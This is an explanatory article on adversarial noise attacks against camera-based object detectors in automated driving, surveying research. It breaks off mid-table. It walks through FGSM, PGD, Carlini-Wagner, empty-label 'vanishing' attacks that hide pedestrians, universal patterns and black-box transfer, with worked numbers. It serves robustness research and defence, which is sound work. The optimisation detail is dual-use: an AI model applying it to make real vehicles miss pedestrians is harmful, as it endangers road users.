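# Optimised adversarial noise and general image perturbations in camera-based object detection for automated driving

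## How a camera-based detector finds road users, and what a perturbation is

An object detector takes a camera image and returns a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects it finds. Each box has a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles run detectors on their camera images many times a second, usually alongside radar or lidar, and the software that plans the vehicle's path uses the resulting list. If the list omits a pedestrian standing in the road, the vehicle may not brake.

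Rain, fog, motion blur and sensor noise can all cause errors in that list. An attacker can also cause them deliberately, by computing a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes the detector fail on an image that looks normal to a person. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes this as adding specially crafted noise, and notes that the effects can spread from detection to path planning and motion control. Comparing accidental and deliberate errors requires some knowledge of how detectors work and how researchers score them.

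Brown, Berrio Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users*, report that pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users account for more than half of roughly 1.2 million road deaths a year. These road users are also the hardest to detect, because they take up few pixels and training data contain fewer of them than of cars. The colour-image training set that Brown and colleagues assembled from three public driving datasets has 817,058 labelled cars, 129,825 pedestrians and 16,414 cyclists.

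### One street image through Faster R-CNN

Suppose a camera image is 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, and shows some parked cars and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), is a fixed-class detector, so it can recognise the cars and the pedestrian only if its training data included those classes. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls it a leading choice for high-accuracy work, including autonomous driving. That is generous, since newer detectors score well above it, but it is a useful example because its stages are easy to tell apart and attack researchers still use it.

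The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers (13 in the version described here) that turns it into a feature map. This map is a grid of about 60 by 40 cells, each holding a few hundred numbers that summarise the image around that point. Neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so a distant pedestrian 32 pixels tall spans only two cells vertically.

Next, a small network called the region proposal network slides over the feature map and marks places that might contain an object of any kind. At every cell it considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 anchors for the whole image. For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score for how likely it is to contain an object, and four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit. For example, if an anchor is 91 pixels wide and centred at x = 500,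 and the pedestrian's true box is 82 pixels wide and centred at x = 509, the correct output is (509 − 500)/91 ≈ 0.10 for the horizontal shift and ln(82/91) ≈ −0.10 for the width. Each prediction depends on a window of the image 228 pixels across, so pixels well outside the pedestrian's outline affect the pedestrian's score, and an attacker who can alter the whole image can use all of them.

Many of the proposals cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every box that overlaps it too much, and repeating with the boxes that remain. About 2,000 proposals are left, and the 300 with the highest objectness go on to the second stage. The ranking matters a good deal when few proposals are passed on. When Ren and colleagues passed on 100 proposals chosen at random, accuracy on the standard measure (mAP, explained below) was 44.6%,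 against 55.1% with the 100 top-ranked proposals.

The second stage comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (2015). For each proposal, it takes the matching piece of the feature map, computes a probability for every class and for "background", and corrects the box a second time. The probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for one class or for the background leaves less for the rest. Finally, the software drops every detection below a confidence threshold, say 0.5, and runs non-maximum suppression once more to remove duplicates.

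The detector can therefore miss our pedestrian at several points. The proposals that cover the pedestrian may rank below the top 300. The second stage may classify them as background. Or it may assign the right class with a score of 0.45, and the threshold then removes the detection. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in a single pass without a separate proposal step, but they also depend on scores and thresholds.

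### The same image through an open-vocabulary detector

The final layer of a fixed-class detector holds one set of learned weights for each class, so the detector cannot output "e-scooter rider" unless that was one of its training classes. Open-vocabulary detectors replace those weights with vectors computed from a text prompt, in which the user names the objects to detect.

The simplest example is OWL-ViT, from *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko et al., 2022). Its image encoder, a vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and computes one output (a "token") for each. A 768 × 768 pixel image with 32-pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. Each token yields one candidate box and one embedding, a vector that describes the candidate's content. A separate text encoder turns the prompt "pedestrian" into a vector of the same length.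 Before any detection training, the two encoders learn to give matching images and texts similar vectors, using a very large set of image-text pairs (billions in the largest versions).

The detector then compares each candidate with the prompt. As *Video OWL-ViT* (2023) describes it, the comparison is an inner product of the two vectors, which the model shifts and scales with learned parameters. A sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, makes it a probability:

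$$p = \sigma\left(a\,\langle r, t\rangle + b\right)$$

Here r is the candidate's embedding, t is the prompt's embedding, and a and b are the learned scale and shift. (*RTGen* (2024) uses a similar function in training, a sigmoid of the scaled cosine between the two vectors.) With invented values of a = 20 and b = −5, an inner product of 0.30 gives p = 0.73. If the inner product falls to 0.22, p falls to 0.35, and a threshold of 0.5 removes the pedestrian. Each prompt is scored independently, unlike the classes in Faster R-CNN. There is no "background" class, and a candidate is removed when its score is low for every prompt on the list.

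OWL-ViT needs no region proposals or non-maximum suppression, because its training pairs each real object with a single prediction. If the user prompts it with all of a dataset's class names, it works as a fixed-class detector.

Grounding DINO mixes image and text much earlier than OWL-ViT does. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which uses the term "open-set" for the same task, runs the image features and the text features through six layers in which each attends to the other. From more than 10,000 image tokens, the model picks the 900 that best match any word of the prompt, refines them in six further layers, and scores each against the words by a dot product. Its larger version, after training on the COCO benchmark, reached 62.6 points of average precision there, against 42.0 for the stronger of two Faster R-CNN models in the same comparison. Because the image feeds into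 the text features, image noise can change both the candidate's features and the text features they are compared with, whereas in OWL-ViT the vector for "pedestrian" does not depend on the image, so noise can change only the candidate's features.

The main advantage of *YOLO-World* (2024) is its speed. The user writes the prompts once, and the text encoder turns them into an offline vocabulary that becomes part of the detector's weights. *A text-guided vision model for enhanced recognition of small instances* (2026) applies a modified version to drone images with prompts such as "pedestrian" and "truck". YOLO-World compresses each prompt into a single vector, and *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) points out that this loses the word-by-word detail of attributes, locations and relations between objects. This loss hardly matters for a vehicle with a short, fixed list of road users.

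### How researchers score a detector

To decide whether a detection is correct, researchers measure how well its box overlaps the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. For example, a true box might be 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detected box the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give 0.5 and 0.7 as the usual cut-offs, so this detection counts as correct under the first and as an error under the second.

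Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector outputs five "pedestrian" boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
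| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) summarises the table in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each of the four pedestrians accounts for a quarter of the recall axis. The first two count at precision 1.00, the third at 0.75, and the fourth, which the detector never finds, at zero, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ≈ 0.69. Benchmarks compute the area slightly differently, so small differences in AP between papers mean little.

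AP depends only on the order of the detections. If noise lowers the fourth box's confidence from 0.60 to 0.45 without changing the order, the AP stays at 0.69. But a vehicle that ignores detections below 0.5 now misses a pedestrian, and its recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, so a large loss in one class can produce only a small drop in mAP. Ren and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes that include sheep, sofas and potted plants. The mAP was 69.9% and the AP for "person" was 76.3%. If the detector had missed every person in every image but performed the same on the other classes, the mAP would have dropped by 76.3/20 = 3.8 points, to 66.1%. Ren and colleagues saw similar drops when they used one anchor per position instead of nine, which gave an mAP of 65.8% or 66.7%, depending on the anchor's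 size. A drop of this size therefore does not show whether a detector has stopped detecting people.

A single recall figure for all road users can hide a detector's failure to find a rare class. In the training data of Brown and colleagues, cyclists make up about 1.6% of the labelled road users and animals, so a detector that missed every cyclist could still find 98% of the objects.

Several groups have proposed scores that weight errors by danger. Gamerdinger and colleagues object that the standard metrics ignore object types and speeds. They multiply how critical an object is by how severe a collision with it would be, and rate any pedestrian within about 5 to 6 metres as fully critical. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) argues that a safe detector should find as many dangerous objects as possible, even if it raises some false alarms, and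 so weights recall by danger. The choice of score can change how safe a detector appears. In a test reported in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the detector YOLOv3 had a precision of 0.82 but a safety score of 0.14. Attack studies mostly report neither these scores nor recall for pedestrians. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that some papers report the drop in mAP and others an attack success rate, on different datasets, which makes comparison very hard.

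### General perturbations, adversarial noise and patches

A perturbation is any change to the camera image between the scene and the detector. General perturbations, whether natural or simulated, are not tailored to the detector. Brown and colleagues, for example, add artificial blur, sensor noise, rain, fog and snow to their training images. Adversarial noise comes from searching for the pixel changes that most harm a particular detector's performance. Both can look like grain, but they differ in how they are produced. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling the two types "attacks" and "disturbances". It measures their effect as the ratio of average precision (AP) on perturbed images to AP on clean ones. At low strengths, the attacks substantially harmed a Faster R-CNN's performance,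 while the disturbances did not.

Winter and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\ \theta,\ y)$$

Here x is the clean image, δ the noise, θ the detector's weights and y the correct answer. L is the loss, which in a detector usually adds up errors in class, box position and objectness. Training adjusts θ to lower L, while the attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to raise L.

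The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Without it, the attacker could paint the image black. The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm allows each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to move up or down by at most 8 levels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. It measures the total change, so a limit on it permits large changes in a few places.

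Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm used. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values. If each value changes by 8 levels, the L-infinity norm is 8 and the L2 norm is about 10,700. If only the values in a 40 by 40 pixel square change, by 100 levels each, the L-infinity norm is 100, more than twelve times larger, but the L2 norm is smaller, at about 6,900.

Adversarial noise is effective because the attacker computes which values to raise and which to lower, and neither norm measures that choice. If a camera brightens every value by 8 levels, the change has exactly the same norms as noise that raises some values by 8 and lowers the others by 8.

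An adversarial patch is a pattern that occupies one region of the image and is usually not designed to be invisible. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a sign or a shirt. Noise over the whole image is normally a digital attack, in which the attacker alters the image data directly. Most published attacks on detectors are digital.

### What an attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector completely, including its architecture and weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can query the detector and observe its output. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) separates queries that return confidence scores from those that return only the final label, which give the attacker less information. A black-box attacker can also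 compute the noise on a substitute detector and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and may know the architecture but not the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also organises its taxonomy of attacks by white-box access, black-box access and transfer.

Most attacks compute new noise for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern used for all images. Winter and colleagues describe it as generally less effective, but the attacker can prepare it in advance. This helps because a camera delivers many frames a second, which leaves little time to compute new noise for each one.

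*TOG* (2020), an early family of attacks on one-stage detectors, set out three attacker aims that the field still uses. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects that are there. A fabrication attack makes it report objects that do not exist. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place and changes the class. According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), vanishing and fabrication attacks work through the objectness term of the loss, and mislabelling attacks work through the classification term. Rarer aims include shifting the boxes and slowing the detector by flooding non-maximum suppression with false boxes. Many attacks have no specific aim and cause whatever errors are easiest to produce.

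These failures have different consequences on the road. A vanished pedestrian is the most direct danger, and a fabricated one may cause a sudden stop in traffic. A pedestrian labelled "pole" still occupies space in the vehicle's map, but software that predicts movement will treat it as stationary. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) explains that, in the metrics, vanishing adds missed objects, fabrication adds false ones, and mislabelling adds both, since the pedestrian is missing from one class and a false pole appears in another. The survey also notes that some researchers count a vanishing attack as successful only if every box in the image disappears. By that standard, an attack that erased the only pedestrian but left the parked cars in place would count as a failure.

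## How adversarial noise is optimised

To compute adversarial noise, an attacker searches for the δ within the budget ε that maximises the detector's loss L(x + δ, θ, y). *TOG* describes this search as training in reverse, since it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which contains one number per colour value. A positive number means that increasing that value slightly would raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all 1.8 million numbers for a 1000 by 600 pixel image in one backward pass through the detector.

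No formula gives the exact best noise for a deep network, so every practical method is an approximate search. How the detector fails depends largely on which parts of the loss the attacker uses.

### The terms of the loss and the failures they produce

Winter and colleagues split a detector's loss into three terms. The classification term is

$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i\in O}\sum_{c} y_i^{(c)} \log \hat p_i^{(c)}$$

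where O is the set of candidate boxes matched to real objects, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p̂ is the predicted probability. A pedestrian with a probability of 0.9 for "pedestrian" adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, the same pedestrian adds 2.30. Noise that raises this term moves probability to other classes, so it tends to cause mislabelling. In Faster R-CNN the probability can also move to "background", and then the pedestrian vanishes.

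The localisation term compares the predicted box b̂ with the true box b, in position (x, y), width and height:

$$L_{loc} = \sum_{i\in O}\ \sum_{j\in\{x,y,w,h\}} s\big(b_i^{(j)}-\hat b_i^{(j)}\big),\qquad s(z)=\begin{cases}0.5z^2 & |z|<1\\ |z|-0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Noise that raises the detector's localisation loss shifts or resizes the predicted boxes. If the overlap between a pedestrian's predicted box and the true box falls below the IoU cut-off, the prediction counts as a false detection and the pedestrian counts as missed, although the vehicle may still have a box close to the pedestrian.

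The objectness term covers all N candidates, including those over empty road:

$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log \hat o_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat o_i)\,\big]$$

Here ô is the predicted objectness, and y is 1 if the candidate covers a real object. Adversarial noise can raise this term either by lowering the score of a real object, so the detector misses it, or by raising the score of an empty candidate, so the detector reports an object that isn't there.

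Early attacks on detectors differed mainly in which loss terms they used. According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) uses only classification terms. It gives each region proposal a random wrong label and lowers the probability of the correct class relative to the wrong one, summed over all proposals. It also relaxes non-maximum suppression in the region proposal network, so that only proposals overlapping by more than 90% count as duplicates. This leaves many more proposals to attack and makes a neighbouring proposal less likely to still produce the correct detection. Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) attacks the region proposal network itself, through objectness and box position. Neither attack applies directly to one-stage detectors, which have no proposals.

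### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,\theta,y)\big)$$

Every value with a positive gradient goes up by ε, and every value with a negative gradient goes down by ε. Close to the clean image, the loss is roughly linear, so the noise changes it by about the sum, over all values, of gradient times change. Because the budget limits each value separately, this sum is largest when every value moves as far as the budget allows in the direction of its gradient. The largest sum is ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the mean absolute gradient.

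The factor n makes faint noise strong. Suppose m is 0.0001, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 in one value then raises the loss by about 0.000003. Across 1.8 million values, the total increase is about 5.6. If all of this increase came from the classification term of one pedestrian, the probability of "pedestrian" would drop from 0.9 to about 0.003.

For a linear model, FGSM finds the best possible noise. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Noise with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits. In a deep network, the loss is not linear, so the gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide to the loss eight levels away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes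 that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest effective noise.

An attacker can use the same step to cause a chosen error. In the formula given in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker replaces the correct answer y with the desired wrong answer t and subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for t.

### PGD: many small steps

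The obvious improvement is to take a small step, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this method under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), and it remains the usual reference attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,\theta,y))\big)$$

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value separately.

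This example uses a single colour value of 120, a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and invented gradient signs. The permitted range is 112 to 128. PGD often starts from a random point in that range, here 123.

| Step | Sign of gradient | Value after step | Value after projection | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 123 | +3 |
| 1 | + | 125 | 125 | +5 |
| 2 | + | 127 | 127 | +7 |
| 3 | + | 129 | 128 | +8 |
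| 4 | + | 130 | 128 | +8 |
| 5 | − | 126 | 126 | +6 |
| 6 | − | 124 | 124 | +4 |

At step 5 the sign of the gradient for this value changes, although the value has stayed the same since step 3, because the other 1.8 million values have changed. In the new image, darkening this value raises the loss. FGSM would have set the value to 128 or 112 using only the first gradient and left it there. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255, so a nearly white value of 252 can rise by only 3 levels.

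TOG uses almost exactly these settings, with a budget of 0.031 and a step of 0.008 on the 0-to-1 scale. It starts from the clean image and takes ten steps. Ten steps of 2 levels add up to 20, more than the 16 levels between the two ends of the permitted range, so a value that first moves in the wrong direction can still reverse. The attack stops early if it reaches its goal.

This kind of search could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different noise patterns, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will find much higher losses. But their evidence comes from classifiers of small images. A detector's loss is summed over thousands of candidate detections, and a high total can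 come from quite different failures.

### Carlini-Wagner: a penalty instead of a cap

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the noise and maximise the damage. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the damage and minimise the size. In its simplest form, their attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$$

The function f is a margin. If the attacker will accept any wrong class, f is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, or zero if that difference is negative. These are the raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. The constant c weights the margin relative to the size of the noise.

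For example, suppose that "pedestrian" leads by 1.5 on the clean image, and that the smallest noise that removes the lead has a squared size of 2. With c = 1, the objective is 1.5 for the unchanged image and 2 for the successful noise, so the minimum does not fool the detector. With c = 10, the objective is 15 for the unchanged image but still 2 for the successful noise. The attacker therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest noise that works. The attacker also writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

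This takes many more gradient computations than PGD because each value of c needs its own search. The method is suited to finding how little noise is enough for a given image. Studies that compare detectors at a fixed noise budget mostly use PGD or a related method.

### Ghost objects and the empty label list

Running PGD on the full loss often fails to hide a pedestrian, because the attack can raise the objectness term far more by inventing objects than by hiding real ones. Suppose a street image shows five road users, and a one-stage detector outputs 10,000 candidates, of which five are responsible for the real objects. Pushing a real object's score from 0.99 to 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, and so does pushing an empty candidate's score from 0.01 to 0.99. Hiding all five road users therefore adds about 23, while inventing 50 objects adds about 230.

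The imbalance is there from the first step. The derivative of the loss with respect to a candidate's raw score (before the sigmoid) measures how strongly that candidate influences the gradient:

| Candidate | Objectness | Maximising the loss on the true labels | Minimising the loss on an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a pedestrian | 0.95 | pushes down, strength 0.05 | pushes down, strength 0.95 |
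| Covers empty road | 0.01 | pushes up, strength 0.01 | pushes down, strength 0.01 |

When the attacker maximises the loss on the true labels, the five real objects have a combined strength of 0.25 and the empty candidates a combined strength of about 100. An empty candidate's strength also grows with its score. Many detectors weight empty candidates differently in the loss, which changes the ratio but usually does not reverse it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem on driving images, where their noise made the detector report cars and pedestrians that did not exist.

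The remedy is to change the labels. The attacker gives the loss an empty list, as though the correct answer were that the image contains no objects, and then minimises:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,\theta,\varnothing))\big)$$

With an empty list of target objects, the optimisation pushes down every candidate's score, and confident detections have the most influence. TOG uses the detector's full loss, while the later *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* uses only the objectness term. For a loss like YOLOv3's, the two are equivalent, because the classification and localisation terms sum errors only over listed objects and are therefore zero when the list is empty.

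Attackers can cause other failures by changing the list. If the attacker maximises the loss on the empty list, the detector fabricates objects. To make the detector mislabel objects, the attacker minimises the loss on a list of the detector's own boxes with changed classes. TOG tries both the second most likely class and the least likely class as the new label. To hide only the pedestrian, an attacker could use the detector's own output with the pedestrian deleted. The detector should then still find the parked cars.

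### What NumbOD adds to PGD

*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 8/255 cap and the repeated gradient steps but replaces the detector's loss with one designed for the attack. For each object, the attack targets the k predicted boxes that overlap it best and, separately, the k best-overlapping boxes with the right class. It ignores the other predicted boxes, so empty road no longer dominates the gradient.

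The attack then minimises a sum of several terms. One is the distance between the corners of each selected box and the point (0, 0) at the edge of the image, and minimising it shrinks the boxes and moves them away from the objects. Another lowers the log-probability of the true class and raises that of the background, which has much the same effect as an empty label list. The last term uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into smooth shading and fine detail such as edges and texture. This term keeps the change in shading small and makes the change in detail large, on the theory that detectors rely heavily on texture.

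Zhou and colleagues compared several attacks on Faster R-CNN at the same budget. The scores are mAP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5, on the COCO and PASCAL VOC benchmarks:

| Attack | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 74.5 |
| FGSM | 17.8 | 33.2 |
| PGD | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| DAG | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| TOG | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| NumbOD | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Most of the improvement in attack strength comes from using many optimisation steps instead of one. PGD, which uses many, removes more than 90% of the COCO score, and NumbOD removes most of what is left. Part of NumbOD's advantage over PGD may come from longer optimisation, since NumbOD runs for 50 steps and the comparison does not give step counts for the other attacks. TOG, a form of PGD, does worse than plain PGD on COCO but better on PASCAL VOC, so settings probably matter about as much as design. NumbOD's noise and PGD's score almost the same on the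 paper's measures of visibility.

The paper calls NumbOD "model-agnostic", meaning that its loss uses only a detector's final outputs and so fits both one-stage and two-stage designs. The attacker still needs the detector's weights to compute the gradient.

Other recent attacks change different parts of the procedure. ShiftAttack, described in the survey by Winter and colleagues, raises the confidence of badly placed boxes until non-maximum suppression keeps them and deletes the well-placed ones. AFOG (2025), designed for transformer-based detectors, learns a map of the image regions where noise does the most harm and concentrates the noise there.

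### Fitting one pattern to many images

For a universal perturbation, the attacker searches for a single δ that works on average over a set of training images. TOG's version starts with a blank pattern. It adds the pattern to a training image, computes the change that would make the detector miss more objects in that image, adds this change to the pattern, clips the result to the budget, and moves on to the next image. Fitting used up to 50 passes through 12,800 images, or at most 640,000 updates. The search can end sooner, once the detector misses a chosen share of the objects in the training images.

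Fitting the universal pattern took 8 hours for one version of YOLOv3. Applying it then took 0.00136 seconds per image, whereas computing fresh vanishing noise took 0.37 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second would deliver 11 new frames in that time. These times were measured on a consumer graphics card from 2019, and current hardware would narrow the gap. The universal attack is weaker because no single pattern can follow the gradient of every image. TOG describes it as black-box, since the attacker needs no access to the detector while the attack runs. This is a loose use of the term when fitting the pattern requires the weights of the same detector.

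Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, fit one noise pattern to all the frames of a video clip. They average the loss over the frames and, like Carlini and Wagner, penalise the size of the noise instead of capping it. Their penalty includes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the noise with each colour channel treated as a matrix. This favours noise built from a few row and column patterns, which looks like regular structure in the background. A penalty on the sum of absolute changes produced flickering specks that trailed behind moving objects. They attacked Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, on videos that included surveillance footage. A vehicle's camera moves, so its background changes constantly, and a pattern fitted to one clip might not work on the next street.

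### Attacking without the weights

Without the weights, the attacker cannot run backpropagation, but can estimate the gradient from queries if the detector returns confidence scores. Suppose adding a faint random pattern to the image lowers the pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.89, and subtracting it raises the score to 0.91. Adding a little of the pattern will then help to hide the pedestrian. The attacker repeats this test with many patterns and combines the results into an approximate gradient for one PGD step. Attackers test whole patterns because testing each colour value separately would take at least 1.8 million queries per step. Other query attacks don't use gradients. Evaporate Attack, for instance, combines a genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation, two methods that keep a population of candidate noises and refine the best ones.

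An attacker can avoid most of these queries by running PGD or a similar method on a substitute detector whose weights are available, and relying on the noise to transfer to the target. This works best when the two detectors share components. Many detectors use the same few backbones, and Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA) exploits this by training a generator network to produce noise that corrupts the backbone's feature map. According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, such noise should work on any detector with the same backbone. OSFD (2024) also manipulates features, suppressing the most significant ones and amplifying those around them. However, Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors.

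Noise fitted to one substitute may exploit quirks that no other detector shares. An ensemble attack reduces this risk by optimising against M detectors at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_m(x+\delta)$$

Here L_m is an attack loss on detector m, for example the loss on an empty label list, and α_m is that detector's weight. Context-Aware Transfer Attack (CAA) combines an ensemble with knowledge of which objects usually appear together, so that its false labels fit the scene. EBAD (2023) uses queries to the target to adjust the weights α_m and make the best use of each substitute.

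Results for these attacks at "the same ε" may not be directly comparable, because the attacks apply the limit differently. Winter and colleagues found that EBAD caps the finished noise at ε, whereas CAA caps only each step, so the total can exceed ε. OSFD with ε set to 5 produced changes of up to 7 levels.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which is a patch attack rather than a noise attack. It optimises a visible, printable pattern that is placed on the target object. Its addition to the ensemble method could also apply to noise. After each step, AdvAD lowers every detector's weight in proportion to that detector's loss, then rescales the weights to a fixed total. For example, with two detectors at weights of 0.5, losses of 0.8 and 0.2, and a rate of 0.1, the weights fall to 0.42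 and 0.48, and rescaling brings them to 0.47 and 0.53.

The rule moves effort away from the hardest detector, because a high loss here means that the patch does not yet fool that detector. This is a little surprising in an attack meant to work on all of them, but Zhu and colleagues justify it as a way to stop one detector from dominating. The measured benefit is small, as the adaptive weights lowered mAP on the three test detectors by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The choice of detectors in the ensemble made a much larger difference. A patch optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN left SSD, an older one-stage detector outside the ensemble, with an mAP of 32.1 on COCO. When SSD replaced Faster R-CNN in the ensemble, SSD's mAP fell to 21.0.

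## What the attacks do to Faster R-CNN and other fixed-class detectors

Adversarial noise can cause an error at any step of Faster R-CNN, but a later step can sometimes correct it, so an attack has to do more than corrupt one box.

### Where a two-stage detector breaks

RAP, the attack on the region proposal network, tries to stop the pedestrian's proposals from forming. As *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* sets it out, the attack minimises

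$$\sum_{j} z_j\left[\log \hat C_j + \|\hat b_j-\tau\|^2\right]$$

where Ĉ is a proposal's objectness, b̂ its predicted shift and size, and τ a set of deliberately large offsets. The factor z is 1 for proposals that cover an object and 0 for the rest. Lowering Ĉ pushes the pedestrian's proposals down the ranking. If none of them is among the 300 that go on, the second stage never examines that part of the image and can't recover the pedestrian.

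The other term in the sum makes the surviving boxes drift. In the earlier example, an anchor 91 pixels wide needed a horizontal shift of 0.10 of its width to fit the pedestrian. If noise raises this to 0.60, the box is about 46 pixels too far right, and its IoU with the true box, which is 82 pixels wide, is about 0.29. More than half of the drifted box covers road, so the second stage may well classify it as background. But the second stage also corrects box positions and may move this one back.

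An attacker can instead leave the proposals unchanged and alter the class that the second stage assigns to them. Several proposals usually cover the same pedestrian, and the noise has to work on all of them, because one correctly classified proposal above the confidence threshold is enough for a detection.

Non-maximum suppression can also fail, because it removes only boxes that overlap. If noise shrinks two boxes whose centres are 10 pixels apart from a width of 40 pixels to 8, they no longer overlap and both survive. Daedalus, an attack included in the survey by Winter and colleagues, uses this effect to fill the output with dense false boxes.

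The same step, non-maximum suppression, can also keep a pedestrian detected. When noise removes the best box, a slightly worse one that this step would have deleted can take its place. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) calls this detection regeneration, and counts a person as vanished only if no remaining "person" box matches them.

### DAG and the problem of new proposals

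Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced DAG in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* and ran into a similar problem one stage earlier. They computed noise that caused the proposals from the clean image to be misclassified. But the noise also made the region proposal network produce different proposals, which the second stage could still classify correctly.

This is why DAG relaxes non-maximum suppression in the proposal network. Raising the overlap cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 leaves about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300, so almost any new box lies within a few pixels of one that the noise already causes the detector to misclassify. DAG keeps the proposals that overlap a real object (IoU above 0.1) and have a score above 0.1 for its class. For each image, it randomly picks one wrong class for each correct class, so every "person" proposal in the image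 moves towards the same wrong class, such as "sofa". Each step of the search uses only the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. For the larger of the two backbones below, the search took 41 steps on average.

These are the mAP scores on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images:

| Faster R-CNN backbone and training data | Clean | DAG noise | Same noise, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
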